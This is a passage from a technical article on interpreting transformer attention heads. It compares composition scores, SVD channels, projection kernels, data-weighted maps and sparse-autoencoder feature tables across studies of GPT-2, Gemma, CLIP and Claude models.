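The SVD shows what the score measures. Let a_k and σ_k be the write directions and strengths of head 1, and let d_l and τ_l be the read directions and strengths of head 2. The square of the numerator is then

Σ_k Σ_l σ_k² τ_l² (d_l · a_k)².

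The score is high if the strongest write directions of head 1 line up with the strongest read directions of head 2. It is 0 if head 2 can't read anything that head 1 writes, and it can't exceed 1. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a squared dot product of 1/768 on average, so unrelated heads score about 0.036, the square root of 1/768, whatever their strengths. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

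Their published diagram of these scores for a two-layer model was wrong because of the Frobenius norm bug. For the connection through the keys, they meant to compute

‖W_Q²ᵀ W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹‖,

but their software computed

‖W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹ W_Q²ᵀ‖.

The second expression starts from the directions that head 2's queries use, passes them through head 1, and measures how much reaches head 2's keys. It is large if the queries match the information that head 1 has moved, which is why the faulty score responded so strongly to induction heads.

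The corrected diagram still shows the strong connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads. It also connects two of the induction heads to an extra first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, but the diagram was the main evidence that the model's heads interacted in just one way, so that conclusion was too simple.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

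The composition score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed the score for heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These heads didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

The researchers suspected that the heads communicate through only one or two dimensions, which the score for the whole matrix would hide. They therefore split the earlier head's map into its 64 pairs of directions and computed a separate score for each pair. A calculation for two invented heads with 64 equally strong directions each shows why this helps:

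| Overlap between what head 1 writes and head 2 reads | Score for the whole map | Score for a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.036 | none shared |
| One shared direction, the rest by chance | 0.039 | 0.125 |
| All 64 directions shared | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A single perfect channel hardly changes the score for the whole map, and ordinary variation between heads could easily hide the difference. But the channel's own score is more than three times that of the other directions.

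Merullo and colleagues applied this to the Mary and John task. When a sentence mentions John twice, "duplicate token" heads mark the repetition, and "inhibition" heads use this mark to reduce the name movers' attention to John. They label pairs of directions by layer, head and position in the SVD, so 8.6.2 belongs to head 8.6. The score between 8.6.2 and name mover head 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's 64 pairs. If the scores were normally distributed, one would expect the highest of 64 to be only about 2.4 standard deviations above average, so a score this high is unlikely to be chance. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant pair each. Duplicate token head 3.0 used two pairs, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, to pass information to inhibition head 7.9.

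To test whether these channels matter, the researchers set the strength of one pair to zero, rebuilt W_V and W_O from the rest, and ran the model. They measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the pair with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, but removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. The reductions are sizeable because each test removed only one of the 64 pairs in a single head, and other heads do the same job.

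To find out what the channel transmits, they replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of its write direction 8.10.1, using 100 sentences in which the correct name came first and 100 in which it came second. Scaling the vector one way made head 9.9 attend less to the name that came first, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the name that came second, regardless of which was correct. Random heads and other directions didn't have this effect.

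Because the researchers took the vector from the weights, it contained no information about Mary, John or which name was repeated. Its sign therefore signals order. No token stands for "avoid the first name", so a researcher who saw only head 8.10's token map would be unlikely to find this function.

The same mechanism helps explain a weakness in a second task. When GPT-2 recalls an item from a list, it does worse as the list grows, and its accuracy depends heavily on the item's position. Merullo and colleagues found a three-dimensional subspace in which the model represents the positions of list items. Longer lists crowd this subspace, and the model distinguishes the items less reliably. Editing the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent, which is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation with list length alone.

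The researchers found no channel of this kind for connections through the keys, including the one between previous-token and induction heads. This may be because a previous-token head has to convey which of thousands of possible tokens came just before, and one or two dimensions would hardly be enough. If so, splitting a map into single directions works best for simple signals.

Merullo and colleagues also recovered almost the whole circuit for the Mary and John task from GPT-2's weights alone. But they already knew some pairs of heads that interact, and looked for others that used the same channels. It is less clear how well the method would work on a task nobody had studied by other means.

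### Heads that may erase information

The eigenvalues of W_OV can reveal a function that has nothing to do with later heads' attention. A head that attends to its own position reads a vector and adds its output to that same vector. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ, and the head gives its own position an attention weight of A, the component along v is multiplied by

1 − Aλ,

ignoring normalisation. With λ = 1.1 and A = 0.9, the factor is 0.01, so the head removes almost all of that component. With λ = 3 it is −1.7, so the head reverses the component and makes it larger. A negative eigenvalue therefore shows that a head opposes a direction, but its size and the attention weight determine whether the head erases it.

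This calculation applies to the heads with large negative eigenvalues, which Elhage and colleagues suspected of clearing space in the residual stream. Space may be scarce because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which could also clear space.

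They noted that such heads and neurons might delete information only under certain conditions. To test this, one could measure the component along v before and after the head acts, then restore it and check whether later layers do worse. If restoring it changes nothing, the head may be doing something else.

### Comparing whole subspaces

The composition score also depends heavily on the strongest directions. Suppose two heads each have one direction with a strength of 10 and 63 with a strength of 1. If the earlier head's strong write direction matches the later head's strong read direction, the score is about 0.61, even if the other directions overlap only by chance. Two heads that share all 64 directions at equal strength score much lower, at 0.125.

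*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ignores the strengths and compares only the subspaces. For the write subspace of one head and, say, the query subspace of another, one first finds the two directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. One then repeats this among the directions at right angles to those already chosen. The resulting θ_1 to θ_64 are the principal angles, and the projection kernel is

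PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64.

This measure of overlap runs from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones. It is 5 if the subspaces share exactly five directions and are otherwise at right angles. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small would have an average overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the kernel was high only between the top induction head and the two main previous-token heads. The composition score found only one of these two connections and gave relatively high values to many other pairs of heads.

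In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed fairly well overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Some of this drop occurs because the selection excludes all the pairs that both measures rank low. Still, a researcher who inspects only the top pairs would get quite different lists from the two measures.

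The kernel's list looked more plausible. Its 20 strongest connections through the queries included those from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers. Its strongest connections through the keys included several from previous-token heads to induction heads. But only one of the top 20 connections through the values linked two heads with known roles. Head 4.7, which the paper classifies as an "identity head", had strong connections to many later heads.

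These comparisons rely on the roles that earlier studies assigned to heads, mostly for one task. A connection between two heads that those studies did not label may be just as real. The kernel also gives a direction with a strength of 0.001 the same weight as the strongest one, so a large overlap may have little effect on the model.

The paper also criticises the composition score for changing when one rescales coordinates of the stream and compensates in the layers that read them. The kernel has the same problem. If one head writes along (1, 1) and another reads along (1, 0), the kernel is 0.5. If the model stores the second coordinate at ten times its size, the first head writes along (1, 10) and the kernel falls to 0.01, even though the second head receives the same information. As with the singular values of W_OV, folding the normalisation into the weights first avoids the problem.

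### Several functions in one head

The channels in the inhibition heads suggest that a single head can do different things along different directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such subfunctions by learning which pairs of directions a task needs. They gave each pair a mask value m_k between 0 and 1. At 1, the pair responds to the actual text, and at 0, it responds to an altered text with a different answer. They then chose the values to minimise

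KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ_k m_k.

The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second pushes the mask values towards zero, with λ setting the balance between them. The researchers applied this to attention heads and MLP layers in the Mary and John task, a pronoun-choice task and a number-comparison task. In each, a small share of the directions was enough to closely reproduce the model's behaviour. They also found directions that push the prediction towards "he" or "she", and changing the amount written along them changed the pronoun.

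Ahmad and colleagues conclude that heads such as the name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions. Their results show that one task uses only part of a head, but not that each direction has a separate function, because a single function that needs three dimensions would also appear as three directions. The researchers acknowledge that some directions are hard to interpret.

Their SVD also includes the bias terms, which they treat as the head's response to an extra input that always equals 1, so the singular vectors they find aren't quite those of W_OV. These vectors could also change if the extra input were 10 and the biases were a tenth as large, even though the head would behave identically.

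*From Weights to Concepts* labels singular vectors in CLIP's image model, which has no vocabulary to unembed into. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the study projects each singular vector into that space and compares it with the vectors for short phrases. It covers the last four layers of a 24-layer model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 pairs of directions per head, or 4,096 pairs in all.

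Choosing only the nearest phrase can give an incomplete label. A direction for "a red apple" might be labelled only "red" or only "apple" if the list has no phrase for both. The study instead labels each direction with a weighted sum of about five phrases. Each step adds the phrase that best matches the unexplained part of the direction, with a bonus for phrases similar to those already chosen. One head's strongest direction was labelled "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while another's was labelled "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

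The bonus makes the labels easier to read, so their coherence isn't independent evidence that the directions are coherent. The editing results are more convincing. Changing the strengths of selected pairs reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues and improved its image classification without further training. The study also found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a head uses its existing directions.

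### When singular vectors aren't the model's features

The SVD always returns directions at right angles, whether or not the model's own features are. Suppose a head reads a "dog" feature and writes "bark", and reads a "wolf" feature and writes "howl". Let the vectors for "bark" and "howl" be at right angles, but let "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8 because the animals are similar. With all vectors of length 1, the SVD gives

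| Strength | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | dog + wolf | bark + howl |
| 0.45 | dog − wolf | bark − howl |

This describes the matrix correctly, but neither row is one of the two rules the head implements. A researcher would conclude that the head mainly associates canines with the noises they make, and might ignore the weaker row, which distinguishes the two animals.

The SVD also can't return more than 64 pairs for a head in GPT-2 small, although the head may respond to many more features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a method without either restriction. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each with one read direction and one write direction, and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training selects pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given text. The method also tests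 whether the pieces a text doesn't need can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

The study applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many pieces of the value and output matrices had specialised roles but were spread over several heads, which an SVD of one head at a time can't show. The results are less reproducible than those of an SVD, which doesn't depend on a random start. When the procedure was repeated from a different random start, the average cosine between a direction and its best match was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for directions before training.

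But the SVD gives reproducible directions only if the strengths are well separated. If two pairs have equal strengths, rotating their read directions and their write directions together gives another valid SVD. If the strengths are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the directions a lot. For example, the matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by 32 degrees, even though the matrix does almost the same thing as before.

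When the directions change, any token labels attached to them may change too. A simple check is to add a little noise to W_OV and see whether the labels stay the same. If they don't, the plane spanned by the two directions may still be stable, as it is in this example, so it is better to interpret the plane as a whole. The projection kernel avoids the problem because it compares entire subspaces.

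Discarding the weakest pairs also has risks. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weight matrices of trained transformers with what random-matrix theory predicts for matrices that contain no information. The matrices departed from these predictions among both the smallest and the largest singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with directions along which the model's internal vectors vary. This suggests that training has shaped some weak directions to fit the data, although the result concerns weight matrices in general and not only value-output maps.

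### Weighting directions by the data

A strong direction has little effect if the vectors that reach the head hardly vary along it. Suppose one pair has a strength of 10, but the component of x along its read direction has a standard deviation of 0.1. The pair's output has a standard deviation of 1. If a second pair has a strength of 2 and its input component has a standard deviation of 3, its output has a standard deviation of 6. The SVD ranks the first pair higher, but the second moves more information.

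*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* corrects for this by running the model on text and collecting the stream vectors that the heads receive. Let X be the table of these vectors, one per row, after subtracting their average. The SVD of X gives the main axes along which the vectors vary, the columns of a matrix Z, and the amount of variation along each axis, which goes into a diagonal matrix S. The data-weighted map is

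W_data = W_OV Z S.

Multiplying W_OV Xᵀ by its own transpose gives W_OV (XᵀX) W_OVᵀ. Apart from a constant factor, this is the covariance of what the head would write if it attended to each of the positions in X in turn. Input directions in which the data have no component contribute nothing to it.

To compare what two heads write, the study forms M = W_data W_dataᵀ for each and computes

(sum of the products of corresponding entries of M_1 and M_2) / (‖M_1‖ ‖M_2‖).

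The result is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale, and 0 if the heads write to subspaces at right angles. Using W_dataᵀ W_data instead compares what the heads read. Unrelated heads don't score 0. For this model, with a width of 768 and heads of width 128, the study calculates that random heads score about 0.143 on average before data weighting. It therefore compares the weighted results with random matrices weighted in the same way.

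The researchers used this on the model's second layer, where five of the six heads attend at least partly to the previous token. The subspaces these heads read from overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. The subspaces they wrote to overlapped at or slightly above chance. This would fit heads that divide up the information about the previous token instead of redundantly reading the same information, so that together they move more of it than one head could.

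The researchers call these effects very weak. Chance-level overlap also doesn't show that the heads' subspaces are kept apart. Even the head with the strongest previous-token behaviour gives only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so its map also has to serve other purposes.

Data weighting can help separate such purposes. The same heads also attend to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and one piece of the layer's key matrix is important for this on 16 per cent of tokens. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only those tokens, the heads again didn't read from very similar subspaces, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would. Unweighted maps can't show how the overlap differs between behaviours, because W_OV is the same for every text.

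The weighting has drawbacks too. The results depend on the texts chosen, so they no longer describe the head in general. Subtracting the average removes anything the head writes identically for every token. The weighting also treats all the collected positions alike, while the head attends to some far more than others. Weighting each vector by the attention it receives would better reflect what the head moves.

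Large variation on the input side also doesn't guarantee that the output matters. A head may write a lot along a direction that a later layer doesn't use, or very little along one that the layer depends on, as the experiments with single channels in the inhibition heads suggest. Testing whether the output matters requires changing what the head writes along that direction and running the model.

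## Can learned features replace tokens as coordinates?

The rows and columns of a table can also be directions learned from the model's activations, instead of tokens or singular vectors.

### From a dictionary to a table

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like the one that Gould and colleagues trained to study successor heads, can learn such directions. For a residual-stream vector x, an SAE computes

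f = σ(R x + b), x̂ = D f + c,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x, b and c are learned constants, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is a direction called a feature, and f contains the activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present. The rows of R are the directions used to detect the features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises having many features active at once. An SAE usually has far more features than the stream has dimensions, so researchers call the set a dictionary. They label a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly, often with the help of another language model.

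Now take one SAE for the stream that a head reads and another for the stream at a later point. Let d_s be the direction of source feature s and r_t the direction that detects target feature t. If s has activation f_s at position j, the head adds

A[i,j] f_s (r_t · W_OV d_s)

to the input of feature t at position i, apart from normalisation. Collecting the factor in brackets for every pair of features gives the feature table,

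R_out W_OV D_in.

Replacing D_in with W_E and R_out with W_U in the feature table gives the token map C. Like C, the feature table has rank at most d_head and stays the same under a change of coordinates, as long as the dictionaries change too. But a feature's activation can take any positive value, while a token is either present or absent. The target feature also has a threshold, so a positive entry may not be enough to activate it.

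### A write that C misses

An earlier example had two tokens, three dimensions, and a head that copied the first dimension and wrote ten times the second into the third. Call the tokens "cat" and "dog". Suppose a later dictionary has features for "cat", "dog" and "the previous token was dog", which it detects along the three axes. With the two embeddings as source features, the feature table is

| Later feature | From "cat" | From "dog" |
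|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 |
| the previous token was "dog" | 0 | 10 |

C contains only the first two rows. The feature table also includes the head's strongest effect, which a later induction head could use.

This works only because the dictionary has a feature for the third dimension. Without it, the feature table would be identical to C.

The result also depends on how one detects the target features. Some researchers use the decoder directions, the columns of D, on both sides. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "wolf" is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8, and a head copies the stream unchanged. Decoder directions then give an entry of 0.8 from "dog" to "wolf", as if the head converted one feature into the other. The detection directions (1, −4/3) for "dog" and (0, 5/3) for "wolf" give 0 instead. A trained encoder may correct for some of this overlap but isn't guaranteed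 to remove all of it.

### Where features resemble tokens

A feature table would add little to C if every feature stood for one token. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often features correspond to tokens, using only the weights of the model and the SAE. They scored each feature's decoder direction against the unembedding and its detection direction against the embedding. They counted a feature as corresponding to tokens if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on few tokens.

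About a quarter of features in Gemma 2 passed on the output side, with the fewest in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied embeddings, the two sides differed. Output alignment rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50 per cent in the last, while input alignment started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11, less than 1 per cent of features passed on either side.

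The overall shares, including the figure of "a quarter", depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it changed little when they moved the thresholds. It suggests that C is a poor guide to heads in the middle layers of an untied model, where few features look like tokens on either side.

Liu and Deng found many features without token labels that strongly affect the next layer's queries or keys. Removing them changed attention at least nine times as much, at the median, as removing comparable features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that even features that respond to a single token align less with that token's embedding in deeper layers. Their average cosine similarity with the embedding was 0.674, compared with 0.392 for features with several meanings.

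### What the tables contain

Early work on attention features described only the output side. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before W_O, and trained an SAE on the result. Each feature direction then splits into one piece per head, and the length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 76 to 99 per cent of the loss increase caused by setting the output to zero. The researchers judged about 80 per cent of features interpretable, based on 30 from each layer. To find out where a feature's information came from, they still had to run the model on particular texts.

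An informal forum post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, computes feature tables from the weights. It uses published dictionaries of about 16,000 features for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so the table for each head in layer 13 has over 250 million entries. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels.

Some entries make sense. Head 0 connects references to scientific research with verb forms for completed actions, which are common in scientific writing. Others are baffling, such as these entries for head 7:

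| Source feature | Scientific measurements | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| the word "already" | 0.97 | −0.87 |
| punctuation marks | −0.97 | 0.91 |

The post calls such entries nonsensical and suggests that the head's functions may overlap. A simpler possibility is that all four numbers come from one read direction and one write direction, with the two source features having projections of opposite sign on the read direction and the two target features having projections of opposite sign on the write direction. The products along the table's two diagonals would then be equal, and they are close, at 0.89 and 0.84. If so, the four entries look like separate rules but form one pattern, which an SVD of the head would help to reveal.

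The post doesn't check whether the paired features ever occur in the same text. Since 16,000 directions can't all be at right angles in a residual stream with about 2,000 dimensions, some table entries probably reflect chance overlap. The tables also leave out the MLP layer between the head and the layer-13 dictionary.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested feature scores on text in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on each head's output in GPT-2 small and used existing SAEs for the inputs. Their output features are directions in the head's 64-dimensional output before W_O is applied, so the score for source feature s and output feature u is u · W_V d_s. They combined these scores with attention scores to get skip-trigrams made of features. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "then" when "If" appeared earlier.

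For each head, they sampled 100 output features and used the rules to predict when each would be active. Around 100 rules described most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 random places where the feature was inactive. In ordinary text, most features are active rarely and often only weakly, so the rules would probably give more false positives.

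Negative scores also matter. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppresses it by drawing attention away. For first-layer features, adding such a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. A list of the texts that activate a feature most would probably not reveal this effect, because the feature is weak or absent in the texts where it is suppressed.

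### One head, many features, and the reverse

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 per cent of heads have several unrelated roles. A feature table can separate these roles into different rows and columns. But a feature may depend on several heads, and then the table for one head shows only part of the connection.

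Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results that Anthropic published in 2025, studied this with multitoken transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. The multitoken version does this for attention in three steps:

1. It detects features at each source position.
2. It moves each feature's activation to other positions, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
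3. It writes the feature's output direction at the destination.

Each feature has one read direction, one write direction and a list of weights over heads. The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, and induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

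They took this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads. But a mixture of heads could also fit better because several heads do similar jobs independently. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by considering several heads together.

Many heads can carry the same connection between features. In one GPT-2 case from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than 40 heads mediated the connections between features, compared with five after further training to make attention sparse. In the original model, one head's table would have accounted for a small part of the effect.

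Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where a head attends is linked to what it moves, and that learning features for both together works better. Features learned only to reconstruct the stream were often harder to interpret when moved through a single head, which is a reason for caution about tables built from ordinary SAEs. However, the researchers considered some of their comparisons weak.

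Learned features can also split a single function. Multitoken transcoders, attention-output SAEs, and the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) give each feature a single write direction. Luger and colleagues point out that copying needs many directions, so it breaks up into many features. In a token map, copying appears as one pattern along the diagonal.

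### Following features through a text

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used entries of feature tables to find which heads carry information in a given text. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model. For a source feature in one layer and a target feature in the next, a head's contribution is

a_s a_t (v_t · W_OV v_s) A[i,j],

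where a_s and a_t are the activations and v_s and v_t are decoder directions. The bracket is one entry of the head's feature table, and the other factors measure how much that entry matters in this text. The researchers chose adjacent layers because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally". At the first "Sally", a small group of heads turned "Aunt" features into features meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". This is the previous-token step of induction, which the token map does not show. Other heads later turned "Sally" features into features that promote "Sally" as the output.

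Some heads had effects that no single token describes. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" and wrote features for a plausible property. When the colour was red, a different set attended to "banana" and wrote features for a false or discordant statement. Scaling the output of even one of these heads could reverse the model's answer. But most of the experiments changed the features behind the attention pattern, so they are better evidence for the account of where the heads attend than for individual entries of the value-output table. The researchers didn't know exactly which information about the banana the heads were using.

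A head's role in one text may not be its usual role. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying heads across a broad range of text. It shows where a head attends, groups similar cases, and breaks down attention scores and outputs into features from a dictionary of 10 million.

One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to measure the width of a line of text. HeadVis showed that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for these cases, which suggests three functions. But examples didn't give a complete rule for any of these functions. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the feature breakdowns had not revealed.

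Another head showed why features can be more informative than tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and written features about Zambia there. The later head's keys read those features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that the head picks out places that don't belong together. However, replacing it with other African countries also lowered the attention, to a median of 0.27, so the hypothesis explains only part of the behaviour.

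### Errors, labels and cost

An SAE never reconstructs every vector exactly. If ε is the part it misses, then x = D f + c + ε, and the head also writes W_OV ε. No feature represents that contribution, even when it is important. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model recognised the right answer to a multiple-choice question because the relevant inputs were part of this error. They had chosen residual-stream SAEs partly because alternatives based on transcoders accumulated larger errors across layers, but with these SAEs the steps through MLP layers were nonlinear and so harder to interpret.

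The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that removing the error terms severely disrupts the model. One measure of the problem is the share of influence from input tokens to an output that passes only through features, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) calls the replacement score. The score doesn't measure accuracy alone, since one of the four designs in that study ranked second on it despite having the worst reconstruction. That design had 452 active features per token, which gave the influence more routes through features.

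Different dictionaries also give different tables for the same head. The review notes that separate dictionaries for each layer can learn the same feature again, so a head that merely copies a feature may appear to convert it into another. Friedman and colleagues suggest learning the input and output features together while favoring short rules. A learned dictionary may not be the best choice of units, however. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons, and that keeping only the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. That result concerns MLP layers, but it is a reason to compare learned features with simpler alternatives in attention too.

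Feature labels can also be wrong. A label based on a feature's strongest activations may miss what the feature does when it activates weakly, and the Gemma 2 post reports that the label "product descriptions" kept appearing for unrelated text. A token's label can't be wrong in this way, although its embedding may carry information that the label doesn't suggest.

Computing C also requires only the model's weights. Computing a feature table requires the weights and a dictionary trained on the model's activations, and any gap in the training text may become a gap in the table. (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks up the weights rather than the activations, but this also requires training on text.) With 10 million features on each side, a full table would have 100 trillion entries per head, so in practice researchers compute entries only for features that are active in a text or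 that they already want to compare.

### Comparing the two tables directly

No published study appears to have compared how well feature tables and token maps predict what the same heads do. The two approaches sometimes find the same functions. Kissane and colleagues' features for GPT-2 small included some for succession, copy suppression and predicting names, all of which researchers had also found with token maps. In HeadVis, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Finding the rhyme required features, but the head copied the line break, which a token map could plausibly have shown.

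A direct comparison could change one side of the table at a time:

| Table | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| W_U W_OV W_E | tokens | tokens |
| W_U W_OV D_in | features | tokens |
| R_out W_OV W_E | tokens | features |
| R_out W_OV D_in | features | features |

If W_U W_OV D_in predicted a head's direct effect on the logits much better than C did, the raw embeddings would be the main problem. If a head had little direct effect but R_out W_OV W_E predicted which later features it activated, the unembedding would be the problem. GPT-2 small would be a good place to start, since SAEs already exist for its residual stream and the functions of several of its heads are well understood.
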